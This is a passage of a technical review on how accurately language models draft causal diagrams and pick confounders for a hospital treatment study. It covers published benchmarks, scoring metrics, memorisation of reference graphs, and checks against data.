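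But a language model can write a plausible reason for each of the 37 missing arrows in a typical diagram within seconds. When human authors leave the reasons out, readers can at least see that they are missing. If the AI always supplies them, the hospital will need another sign that a person has considered them. It could have a ward doctor list the causes of death and of treatment before seeing the diagram, then record what the doctor added, removed or questioned. The list would give the hospital a chance to notice that severity was missing, and the record would show whether anyone had reviewed the diagram. Experiments on how people read diagrams can help show how well such a review would work.

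## Which confounders do language models leave out or wrongly add?

Language models tend to pick too many variables when they choose confounders from a list, and they can also miss important ones when they have to propose the variables themselves. An omission is usually the worse mistake because nothing in the diagram shows that a variable is missing. A wrong addition may do no harm unless the variable is a mediator or a collider, but a long list of doubtful candidates takes up reviewers' time.

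### Fifteen diagrams for a statin study

Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, had two OpenAI models draw diagrams for a hypothetical study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease. They chose a heavily researched question so that the models' training text would contain plenty of relevant knowledge. They gave GPT-4o four prompts: a plain request, a request with a published diagram as an example, step-by-step instructions from a tutorial, and a request to reason step by step. The other model, o1, which is designed to reason before it answers, received only the plain request. They ran each prompt three times in separate conversations, which produced 15 diagrams.

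The researchers checked each diagram for seven items from a standard score of a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease: age, gender, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking.

| Model and prompt | Items included in each run (of 7) | Missing, apart from race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 6, 5, 6 | Gender once |
| GPT-4o, example diagram | 6, 5, 5 | Cholesterol twice |
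| GPT-4o, instructions | 6, 5, 5 | Cholesterol once, gender once |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 6, 6, 6 | Nothing |
| o1, plain request | 5, 5, 5 | Cholesterol three times |

All 15 diagrams left out race. Seven included the other six items, and the remaining eight also missed a second item. The paper's abstract says that more than half of the diagrams included six of the seven items, but seven out of 15 is 47%.

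All three diagrams from o1 had the same two gaps. An overseer who reran the prompt to check the first diagram would have found the same items each time and might have been wrongly reassured.

Only seven of the 15 runs gave any sources. In the three runs with an example diagram, GPT-4o cited 31 papers. Six of them did not exist, and four had a wrong name, year or title. A reviewer who asks for evidence behind each arrow therefore has to look up the papers too.

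One diagram contained a loop, with arrows in both directions between statin use and cholesterol. High cholesterol leads doctors to prescribe statins, which then lower it. Cholesterol before treatment is therefore a confounder and cholesterol afterwards is a mediator, so each needs its own node. Aziz and Brookhart's completeness score gave a point for including cholesterol in any role, so a diagram that showed it only as a mediator would have earned the point while omitting an important confounder.

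A risk score is also an odd standard for confounders, because it lists variables that predict disease, and a predictor is a confounder only if it is also connected to who gets the treatment. The list works better for statins than for most drugs, since doctors often use such scores to decide who needs a statin. When they do, every item in the score affects treatment, including race if the score uses it. Aziz and Brookhart give a different reason for including race. They say that health disparities in cardiovascular disease are well documented and that leaving race out would probably bias the results.

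Under this yardstick, diagrams get no credit for confounders that are not in the score. Several included income or socioeconomic position, which plausibly affects both statin use and heart disease, but including it did not improve their results.

### 172 candidates from the Coronary Drug Project

*Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) tested models on the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, where men who took their placebo died less often than men who didn't. Three earlier studies, two of them co-written by Murray, had listed the confounders of pill-taking and death. Huntington-Klein and Murray asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 172 candidate confounders. These included variables that experts had chosen, others they had considered and then dropped, and 60 from the trial's records that no earlier study had selected.

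The direct question described patients who did or did not take an assigned drug and asked whether a variable was a confounder, not a confounder, or unclear. The indirect method used separate questions about whether the variable affected pill-taking and whether it affected death, much like considering two arrows in a diagram. GPT-4o and Claude answered each question ten times, and o1-preview answered once.

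When asked the direct question, the models classified about 70% of the variables in the experts' final diagram as confounders. But they were more likely to classify a variable as a confounder if experts had removed it than if experts had added it.

Claude did comparatively well with the indirect method. It called 80–86% of expert-chosen variables confounders, depending on the group, but also 65–74% of the rejected ones. Suppose a researcher gives it 50 true confounders and 50 false candidates, and it performs at the middle of each range:

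| | Called a confounder | Not called a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| 50 true confounders | 42 | 8 |
| 50 false candidates | 35 | 15 |

The researcher gets a list of 77 variables, of which 42 (55%) are confounders. Picking variables at random would have given 50%. Claude's rejections are slightly more informative, since only eight of the 23 rejected variables (35%) are confounders. The list would be much worse if only ten of 100 candidates were confounders. At the same error rates, Claude would find about eight of them and wrongly add about 63 other variables.

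The test was somewhat unfair to the models. In the indirect method, a model could answer that two variables were statistically related but neither affected the other. Huntington-Klein and Murray counted this as a yes, so a variable could be counted as a confounder even if the model's answers included no causal effects. A stricter rule might have produced fewer false positives, but it might also have missed some true confounders.

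Some of the supposed non-confounders are also debatable. The experts accepted cigarette smoking as a confounder, but cigarettes per day is listed as a non-confounder because the trial recorded it for only a sample of the men. Shortness of breath at night and swollen ankles are listed because they are expected side effects of the trial drugs, but both can also be signs of heart failure, which the experts' diagram includes. Huntington-Klein and Murray concede that they cannot prove the experts right when a model disagrees.

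The 2016 re-analysis shrank the false effect partly by adding later values of ten variables, such as heart failure during the trial. The models also missed many of these additions. With the direct question, only GPT-4o labeled at least half of them as confounders. A value recorded after pill-taking began can look like a mediator, so a model that followed the usual rule against adjusting for mediators would wrongly reject it.

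### Different answers to the same question

The models often changed their answers between runs, which suggests that they did not understand the trial better than the experts did. Claude gave the same answer in all ten runs for 65.1% of variables with the direct question and 75.6% with the indirect method. GPT-4o did so for 63.4% and 40.1%. With the indirect method, GPT-4o's ten answers split five to five or six to four for 22.6% of the variables, so a single run on those variables would have been close to a coin toss.

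Huntington-Klein and Murray then moved "Not sure" from the end of the answer options to the beginning and changed nothing else. They sorted variables into those a model always, sometimes or never called confounders, and 36.7% of variables changed category with Claude and 65.7% with GPT-4o. These figures exaggerate the effect of the order, because a drop from ten positive answers to nine counted as a change, and some changes of that size would have happened anyway. Complete reversals, from always to never or the other way, were rarer, at 4.6% of variables (about eight) with Claude and 16.3% (about 28) with GPT-4o.

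Those 28 reversals are hard to attribute to chance, and they show why repeating a prompt is a weak check. An overseer who saw the same answer ten times might have taken it for settled knowledge, even though moving one option would have produced the opposite answer all ten times.

More recent drafting methods may vary less. *DMCD* (2026), which drafts a graph with a language model and then uses statistics, scored ten runs on each dataset and found that the scores generally differed little. They tended to differ more where the descriptions of the variables were vague, so the paper treats variation as a sign that the model needs more information. But two drafts can get the same score when each has one wrong arrow in a different place, and only one of those mistakes might change the adjustment set.

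The hospital could use this variation by running its prompt several times, reordering the variables and rewording the question each time. A doctor would first check the arrows that appear in only some of the diagrams. This would not catch a wrong arrow that appears in every diagram, or an important variable that is missing from all of them, as cholesterol was from o1's.

### Tests of newer models

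The models in both studies date from 2024. Huntington-Klein and Murray designed their test so that others could repeat it on future models, but no one appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Several other tests cover newer models but use different questions and reference lists.

The broadest study, *CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026), gave nine models 80 epidemiological scenarios based on a large US health survey. Twenty were negative controls, where the right answer was that no causal relationship existed. All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrongly reported a causal relationship in at least one of these. Gao and colleagues conclude that the models seem to lack genuine causal reasoning.

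That conclusion is too strong for the result. The abstract doesn't report how many of the 20 controls each model failed. A model that answers each control correctly 90% of the time has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of failing at least one. If nine such models erred independently, all nine would fail at least one control about 31% of the time. The finding shows that the models weren't perfect, but they could still have performed fairly well. The benchmark also included a confounder task, but only as a pass-or-fail check that did not count towards the overall score.

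In *SurroPilot*, Li and Wei (2026) had models choose variables from the records of an HIV trial to study whether a treatment worked by raising patients' counts of CD4 immune cells. The trial had assigned treatment at random, so nothing confounded the treatment itself. The models had to find variables that might confound the link between CD4 count at 20 weeks and patients' later outcomes.

Experts had chosen ten such variables. On average, GPT-5.4 found 88% of them, and 57% of its choices were on the experts' list. These figures imply that it chose about 15 variables, including six or seven that the experts had not. If it had chosen all 23 candidates, 43% of its choices would have been on the list, so it was only somewhat selective.

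Li and Wei considered two variables essential: the CD4 count at the start of the trial and earlier antiretroviral treatment. GPT-5.4 chose each in 92 of 100 runs. Reproducing the experts' patient subgroups required both variables, and GPT-5.4 also did this in 92 runs, so it probably missed both variables in the same eight runs. Hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company would need a model they can run themselves, but the two older open models in this test did much worse. Qwen2.5-14B found 33% of the experts' variables and Llama 3 found 13%.

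In these tests, the models were given the variables. A conference abstract from May 2026 is closer to the hospital's problem because the models had to list the confounders themselves. In *General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis*, Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk asked models for the confounders in a comparison of two multiple sclerosis drugs. They checked the answers against a list of 28 that IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medicines, had narrowed down from 160 variables. Claude Opus 4.5 found 25 of the 28 (89%). Gemini 3 found 12 (43%) and missed important biological markers.

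Opus also proposed many variables not on the list, including insurance status and time since the last relapse, both of which IQWiG had explicitly excluded. Time since the last relapse is arguably a confounder, since a recent relapse might influence both a doctor's choice of drug and the patient's later health. On average, 22% of the two models' citations were fabricated, with invented titles or the wrong journal.

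Wiehe and colleagues favour a specialised retrieval system, apparently their own company's product. It matched the 89%, included none of the excluded variables and invented no citations. But it searched regulatory databases, and if those contained IQWiG's paper, the system could have looked up the answers.

| Test | Model | Experts' confounders found | Model's choices on the experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|
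| Huntington-Klein and Murray | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80–86% | 55% if half the candidates are true |
| Li and Wei | GPT-5.4 | 88% | 57% |
| Wiehe and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 43% |
| Wiehe and colleagues | Gemini 3 | 43% | Not reported |

The rows are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the better recent models leave out fewer confounders than the 2024 models did. The clearest gain is that Opus produced its list without being given variables to choose from. There is less evidence of progress in avoiding wrong additions.

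The most encouraging result on additions comes from Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*. They tested six models on the Asia network, a small diagram of lung diseases and symptoms with eight variables. For each possible arrow, one prompt asked how likely it was that the arrow existed and another how likely it was that it didn't. If the two answers conflicted or neither was clear, the researchers recorded the model as uncertain. Precision then became

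TP / (TP + FP + α·UN)

where TP is the number of correct arrows, FP the number of false ones, and UN the number of absent arrows about which the model was uncertain. The penalty α runs from 0 to 1, so a model can lose less by being unsure than by drawing a false arrow.

Most of the models drew too many arrows. Several connected smoking directly to breathlessness, although according to the descriptions smoking acted through lung disease. GPT-5.2 scored close to 1.00 on every measure and expressed uncertainty more often in such cases. But this example comes from the Asia network, a standard teaching example that models may have memorised, and some of the prompts contained strong hints about the answer. GPT-4.1-mini's combined score rose from 0.29 with only the variables' names to 0.84 with descriptions and causal hints as well.

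A model that can mark arrows as uncertain would be useful to the hospital even if its other answers were no better, because the ward doctor would know which arrows to check first.

### Why models add too much

Much of the over-inclusion seems to come from models mistaking related variables for direct causes. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open models whether one variable directly caused another, using pairs from six published graphs. Where the graph had no arrow from the first variable to the second, they grouped the pairs by how the variables were related.

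| Relationship in the published graph | Models wrongly answered "directly causes" |
|---|---|
| The first affects the second only through other variables | 40.0% |
| The second directly causes the first | 36.0% |
| Any other pair without the arrow | 28.2% |

The three rates should have been about equal if the models had been choosing at random. The models could partly identify which variables were connected, but were often wrong about whether a connection was direct or which way it ran.

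Some of these mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose age affects treatment only by making patients more severely ill, but the model adds an arrow from age straight to treatment. An analyst might then adjust for age unnecessarily, which would usually do little harm. If the model instead reverses the arrow from severity to treatment, severity looks like a mediator, so the analyst would leave it out of the adjustment set. The 18-point error would then return even though severity is in the diagram.

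The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to these errors. It was at least 80% for 80.8% of the false arrows between indirectly related variables and for 84.6% of the reversed arrows. Agreement across differently worded prompts, or across different models, seemed to be a better guide, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Telling the models to reason or showing them examples often made them add more arrows without making those arrows more accurate. The models may add extra arrows because researchers publish far more about links between variables than about pairs with no link, but Kumar and colleagues did not test that explanation.

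*Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) found that graphs drawn by GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 included more real dependencies than graphs learned from data alone, but also more false ones. When a search program used data to revise the models' graphs, it removed some false arrows and some real but weak ones. An overseer worried about omissions might therefore prefer to start with a model's unrevised graph and have a doctor decide what to remove.

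### Why models leave things out

A model is more likely to know about a causal link that its training text mentions often. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, by Feng, Qu and colleagues, studied OLMo and BLOOM, whose training text can be inspected, and found that they were good at recognising causal relations that appeared frequently in that text. If so, a model should know that severe illness causes death but might not know that one hospital reserves a treatment for its sickest patients.

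All 15 statin diagrams left out race, even though it is part of a widely discussed risk score, so frequency doesn't easily explain the omission. The models may have learned to avoid mentioning race unprompted, or to use income and access to care in its place. Aziz and Brookhart's study did not test either possibility.

A more general explanation is that models treat the variables they are given as the only relevant ones. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, February 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 university students. Each task described two causes of one effect in a short story about the economy, the weather or society, then asked for a probability, such as how likely the effect was if the first cause was absent and the second present. The stories gave no figures, so there was no correct answer, and the responses depended on what each person or model assumed.

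To measure those assumptions, the researchers fitted this formula to the responses:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the probability of the effect when both are absent, so b stands for everything the story didn't mention. Suppose each cause has a strength of 0.8. Someone who sets b at 0.3 gives the effect a 30% chance with neither cause present and an 86% chance with one. Setting b at zero lowers those chances to 0% and 80%.

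Dettki and colleagues scored each respondent by subtracting b from the average of the two strengths. A score near 1 means that the respondent treated the stated causes as sufficient and ignored everything else. Most of the models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to 1 in every condition. When answering questions about the original stories without step-by-step reasoning, a few models gave unmentioned causes more weight than the students did.

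Given treatment, age and death, a model with this tendency could fail to flag a missing variable. But the link to confounding is indirect, because b in the formula covers unmentioned causes of the effect, and such a cause is a confounder only if it also influences the treatment. All the tasks used the same collider structure, and none involved listing missing variables. The prompts also didn't specify whether to consider causes outside the story, so the models may have considered only the stated causes while the students drew on everyday experience. If that explains the difference, stating in the prompt that other causes probably exist might remove much of it.

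### Prompts that look for omissions

The direction of the search also affects what a model can find. Causal-Audit worked forwards from the treatment to its effects, so it could never reach severity. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes a system for hospital quality improvement that builds a diagram in five model calls and prompts the model to work backwards from the intervention to find confounders. At the hospital, that means asking why a patient got the treatment, and a natural answer is that she was very ill.

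The model also has to quote the patient's chart, and reviewers can see the diagram, the model's reasoning and the patient's timeline together. This should make made-up evidence easier to catch than in a list of citations. But the model can't quote a doctor's reason for prescribing if the doctor never wrote it down.

Once a model has suggested a missing confounder, the hospital needs to know whether it could be strong enough to matter. One measure of this is the E-value, the smallest association that an omitted confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

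E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the hospital's records, 34% of treated patients and 16% of untreated patients died, a risk ratio of 2.125. The E-value for this ratio is about 3.67. Severe illness was four times as common among treated patients, and severely ill patients were four times as likely to die. Both ratios exceed the E-value, so severity is strong enough to account for the whole apparent harm.

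*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* found that ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated all 11 E-values in its four case studies correctly without being given the formula. DeepSeek V3 made small errors and answered that omitted confounders could "possibly" explain all 11 results, whether the E-value was 1.3 or 4.3. The other three models' answers varied with the size of the effect. A program can easily check the arithmetic. To find out whether a possible confounder is four times as common among treated patients, reviewers would need to check the records or, if no one wrote it down, ask the doctors who chose whom to treat.

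## How accurate are whole graphs drawn by language models, and how much is recall?

Most researchers who test language models on causal diagrams score the whole graph, arrow by arrow, against a reference graph. The models do very well on a few small, famous graphs and much worse on most others.

### How to score a graph

Studies usually report some of these four numbers:

- Precision is the share of the model's arrows that also appear in the reference graph, pointing the same way.
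- Recall is the share of the reference graph's arrows that the model drew. In this sense it has nothing to do with memory.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if no arrow matches.
- Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows that someone would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the model's graph into the reference graph, so lower is better.

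SHD scores from different studies aren't always comparable. Nagesh and colleagues count a reversed arrow as one error, but Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) count it as two in *CausalGraphBench*.

All four numbers weight every arrow equally, which can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the correct diagram for the hospital has the five arrows in the right-hand diagram plus a sixth from age to severity, because older patients tend to be sicker. Two models each draw five of the six and add no false ones.

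| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow left out | severity → treatment | age → severity |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| SHD | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest adjustment set | age | age and severity |
| Estimated effect on the death rate | +18 points | 0 |

The last row uses the 1,000 patients of the same age from the earlier example, for whom the treatment does nothing. In Draft A, severity affects death but not treatment, so it isn't a confounder. An analyst who follows this draft adjusts only for age and reports a harm of 18 points. Draft B is wrong about why some patients are sicker, but it still leads the analyst to adjust for severity.

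*CauTion* (2026) also uses the structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which the model's graph would give a wrong effect of the first on the second. Draft B is harmless but scores worse than Draft A, with 3 errors to Draft A's 2. All three of Draft B's errors concern the effects of severity, which the hospital didn't ask about. It would be more useful to compare the graphs' answers to the hospital's own question.

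Nagesh and colleagues found a real case of this problem. On a graph about Alzheimer's disease, their method, GoT-CD, had the best average F1 (0.69) and SHD (9.4) of three language-model methods. They then used each graph to determine whether a patient's sex affects a cognitive test score, an effect that runs through brain volume in the reference graph. GoT-CD's graphs led to the wrong conclusion in all five runs, mostly because they had no arrow from sex to any other variable. The two methods with worse scores led to the right conclusion in three of their ten runs.

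SHD also favours graphs with few arrows, as *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga, 2024) notes. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B found only 8% of the reference arrows, on average across four graphs, when asked a separate yes-or-no question about each direction of each possible link. It found 80% when a single question offered both directions and "no arrow" as options. But it also drew many more false arrows, and SHD as a share of all possible arrows rose from 0.07 to 0.29. By that measure, the graphs that left out nearly all the reference arrows were much better. An overseer worried about omissions should therefore look at recall first.

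### Early results and the comparison with experts

Statistical algorithms often can't tell which of two variables causes the other, because an arrow in either direction can fit the data equally well. A language model has an advantage when it can read the variables' names, such as "altitude" and "temperature". In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the leading algorithms, including at deciding which of two variables causes the other. Long and colleagues tested GPT-3 on small medical graphs and found that its accuracy depended on the words used to describe a relationship. They advised people to build DAGs with language models only if experts verified them.

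Constantinou and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with algorithms and experts on five subjects. They gave the model only the variables' labels, asked for causal links in ten different wordings, and combined the answers into one graph per subject. They then asked people to rate the three graphs for each subject without revealing where each came from. A graph would score 100 if everyone rated it very accurate and 0 if everyone rated it very inaccurate.

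| Subject (number of variables) | GPT-4 | Experts | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football matches (9) | 70.4 | 69.6 | 42.7 |
| COVID-19 in the UK (17) | 67.7 | 64.5 | 40.5 |
| Property investment (27) | 62.4 | 58.3 | 45.8 |
| Childhood diarrhoea in India (28) | 64.4 | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending by mentally ill prisoners (56) | 58.5 | 51.9 | 51.9 |

GPT-4 came first every time, but the survey collected opinions about accuracy, and Constantinou and colleagues say they can't know whether GPT-4's arrows were right. Only 32 of about 1,500 people responded, and they answered fewer than half of the questions about the largest graphs. Few of them could have known all five subjects well.

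Respondents usually recognised the algorithms' graphs, which contained oddities such as an arrow from cannabis use to age. They mostly mistook the experts' graphs for GPT-4's, and vice versa. The experts' COVID-19 graph had an arrow from deaths to uptake of the second vaccine dose. One respondent called it the kind of reasoning error that language models make, and another thought that no human could have drawn it. But deaths might well persuade people to get vaccinated. A language model trained on a great deal of sensible text will do well if readers judge its diagrams by whether they look sensible.

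The ten drafts also agreed less as the graphs grew. Eight arrows appeared in at least seven of the ten drafts for football, but no arrow appeared that often for reoffending.

### A diagram of sleep and health

In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude as if they were two experts, working with a public dataset of 400 records on sleep, stress, occupation and health. One model interpreted links that a statistical method had suggested and proposed twelve causal relationships. The other reviewed them and confirmed ten.

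The reviewing model also listed possible confounders missing from the dataset, including depression, income and whether people could change their work schedules. These suggestions are plausible and useful, but the final diagram included only the ten variables in the data.

Shaposhnyk and colleagues had no reference graph. They turned each diagram into a Bayesian network, which adds probabilities to the arrows, and measured its entropy, which is the uncertainty of its predictions. The average was 1.42 for the language models' network and 1.48 for both the experts' network and a statistical one. The difference is small, and predictions with low uncertainty can still be wrong. For example, the language models' diagram has heart rate affecting stress, whereas the human experts drew the arrow from stress to heart rate, and entropy can't show which is right. The experts' diagram was also a modest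 standard, since the paper says they had limited knowledge of the case.

### Results on larger collections of graphs

Babakov and colleagues assembled 35 published graphs from medicine, engineering and other fields. With a single prompt per graph, GPT-4o's average SHD equaled the number of arrows in the reference graph. A graph with no arrows would have scored the same, because every reference arrow would be missing. GPT-4o's graphs were more useful than an empty one, since they contained about a third of the reference arrows, but they also contained about as many false arrows as correct ones.

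On graphs with up to ten variables, the single prompt did better than asking about every pair of variables separately. Its SHD was 0.65 per reference arrow, compared with 1.67 for the pairwise method and 1 for an empty graph. But the pairwise method missed only 18% of the reference arrows, while the single prompt missed 39%, so a ward doctor with time to delete false arrows might reasonably prefer the pairwise method.

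The table shows the averages for the five larger open models in Kumar and colleagues' study, which had 31 to 72 billion parameters.

| Graph | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease, 7 variables) | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| COVID-19 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| River ecology | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Liver disease | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Coal gasifier failures | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
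| Nerve and muscle disorders (186 variables) | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

On the largest graph, only about two of every 100 arrows the models drew were in the reference graph. Larger graphs are harder partly because nearly all possible arrows are false. Vocabulary seems to matter too, as the models did better when the descriptions used familiar terms. A hospital that pastes in database codes instead of plain descriptions may therefore get a worse diagram.

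One filter kept only the arrows that appeared under at least four of five prompt styles. It removed 45% of the larger models' arrows and raised average precision from 0.25 to 0.33. F1 barely changed because the filter also removed correct arrows.

Closed models have not done consistently better. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026), the average F1 of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ranged from 0.07 to 0.60 on five graphs. *MaSCoD* (Nakada, Nishiura and Splichal, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.4 on three graphs with 5 to 11 variables. Before checking whether one variable directly affects another, its system proposes third variables that might explain the link and labels each as a possible common cause, mediator or collider.

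Giving the model these possibilities in advance produced higher average recall and F1 than having it generate them while judging the arrow. This held on all three graphs, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, but the rate of false arrows also rose. The trade-off between missing arrows and adding false ones therefore remained in the newer model. Developers have since released stronger models, but nobody appears to have published comparable scores for them.

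### Graphs that models have memorised

Many reference graphs come from bnlearn, a public repository, so a model may have read the answers during training. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models such as GPT-4 only the name of a graph and asking for its variables. The answers were perfect for three of the six graphs, including Alarm, a 37-variable network for monitoring patients. A model can't work out through causal reasoning which 37 variables somebody chose, so it must have seen the list.

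They next supplied each graph's name and all of its variables, and asked for the arrows. F1 was 1.00 for three small graphs (Asia, Cancer and Earthquake) but 0.36 to 0.49 for three larger ones. The perfect scores are weaker evidence of memorisation than a model's ability to list the variables, because a model could work out from the variable names alone that, for example, smoking causes cancer. The results for the larger graphs show that a model can remember a graph's variables without remembering the arrows between them.

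Babakov and colleagues estimated how much memorisation affects the scores. Among graphs with up to ten variables, GPT-4o's SHD per reference arrow was 0.06 for those it appeared to have memorised and 0.80 for the others. But the first group contained only Cancer and Asia, which are simple graphs about familiar diseases, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

Other checks suggest that memorisation is concentrated in a few famous graphs. Kumar and colleagues found signs of it in five of 72 combinations of model and graph, all involving Asia. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano, a small model, recited Asia almost perfectly but showed little or no memory of four other networks. *DMCD* found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) disguised the variables' names and found that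 its method, which combines a model's answers with data, gained no more on the networks that were easier to recognise than on the others. These checks can miss subtler effects, since a model that can't recite a graph may still have learned from it.

Srivastava and colleagues propose testing models on expert graphs published after the models' training cutoff. They collected four such graphs and searched each one outward from its causes, using the breadth-first method of Jiralerspong and colleagues. For comparison, they ran several statistical algorithms on data, some of it simulated.

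| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Language model's F1 | Best algorithm's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 11 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Complications of COVID-19 | 63 | 138 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The same search scored 0.93 on Asia. Memorisation probably explains part of the drop, but the new graphs are also harder. Asia has eight arrows. The Alzheimer's graph has more than twice as many, and it includes each arrow that at least two of five experts drew. Those experts disagreed substantially, so a single expert might not have scored close to 1 either.

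The model's training data probably also covered many of the individual links, even though it didn't include the finished graphs. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses another remedy, assembling new graphs from many separate causal claims. This has the same limit, since a model can't recite a whole graph but may still recall the individual claims.

Graphs that are too new for one model's training text may appear in a later model's, so Srivastava and colleagues recommend collecting more from each year's papers. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo, which came out after their four graphs, and it scored about the same as earlier models. They think the graphs appear too rarely in training text for a model to memorise them.

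### When remembered knowledge is enough

Doctors also rely on memory when they draw diagrams, and this is considered legitimate. Srivastava and colleagues accept that a model that only remembers scientific facts could still save researchers time by filling in the known parts of a graph. Constantinou and colleagues say that GPT-4 learned from so many related examples that removing one graph from its training would probably change little. If the hospital asked about statins, a correct diagram would be equally useful whether the model had remembered it or worked it out.

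This is a good defence of using the models, but it doesn't make the scores more informative. If a model can recite Asia, a graph from 1988, its F1 on that graph is a poor guide to how well it would draw the hospital's diagram.

Oversight also often concerns situations that nobody has studied. If cardiologists have published a suitable diagram, the hospital's staff can read it along with the authors' reasons. They need a drafted diagram most when no such paper exists, for example because the answer depends on prescribing habits on their own wards, which a model can't recall if nobody wrote them down.

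The low score on Swedish bus delays may reflect the same difficulty, since delays depend partly on how a particular network runs. Most real diagrams will mix general knowledge with local facts. The ward doctor could reasonably spend less time checking the arrow from age to death and more time checking the arrows into treatment, where the model has less to draw on.

### Can models supply the effect sizes?

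Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, gave models the correct arrows for seven published graphs and asked how strong each effect was. For each variable, the model reads a description of it and its direct causes, with their units and possible ranges. It then writes an equation such as

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂

where β₁ is the change in Y when X₁ rises by one unit and X₂ stays the same. A program checks whether the equation could produce impossible values of Y, and if so asks the model to try again.

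Yamaoka and colleagues mainly compared the relative sizes of the effects on each variable, which indicate which causes matter more. Suppose the reference values of β₁ and β₂ are 3 and 4. An answer of 30 and 40 would get full marks on this comparison, even though both effects are ten times too large, because the program rescales both pairs to 0.6 and 0.8 before comparing them. The researchers also measured the raw errors, but these depend on the variables' units and are hard to compare between graphs.

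No model did best on every graph. On the relative sizes of effects, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each came first on three graphs and Llama 3.3 70B on one. Answers also varied between runs, although the researchers had set the models to be as consistent as possible. On a graph about muscle wasting in cancer patients, Gemini put the effects on one variable in the right order in all 25 runs, whereas GPT-5.4 did so in only some.

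The researchers then added four false arrows, one at a time, to a graph about household spending. A model that recognised the mistake could have given the arrow an effect of zero. Instead, three of the four models became less accurate about the relative sizes of the effects with every false arrow. GPT-5.4 became more accurate each time, which is hard to explain and doesn't suggest a stable understanding of the subject.

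The test was demanding in some ways. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off and might have done better with it on. The reference values came from particular datasets, so even a human expert couldn't have known them exactly. Even so, Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using language models to estimate effects for real clinical decisions.

For the hospital, the effect sizes matter as much as the arrows, because they determine whether leaving out severity creates a false harm of 18 points or only 3. The hospital would have to look for those sizes in its own records.

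## Can tests against data expose a wrong diagram?

Data can contradict a diagram mainly through its missing arrows, since each usually implies an independence that the hospital can check in its records. These checks can catch a wrongly omitted arrow, but not the mistake in the hospital's diagram, which left out severity altogether.

### From a missing arrow to a prediction

Suppose a higher dose of a drug (A) causes a larger fall in blood pressure (B), which causes dizziness (C). The diagram is A → B → C, with no arrow between A and C. The only path between A and C runs through B, so adjusting for B blocks it, which means B d-separates A and C. By a theorem restated in *Bayesian identification of structural coefficients in causal models*, dose and dizziness must then be independent among patients with the same fall in blood pressure, whatever the sizes of the effects.

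If the effects are linear, the diagram also makes a numerical prediction. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between dose and blood pressure and 0.5 between blood pressure and dizziness. The correlation between dose and dizziness should then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and it should vanish once the analyst adjusts for blood pressure. The partial correlation measures what is left after that adjustment:

(r_AC − r_AB × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

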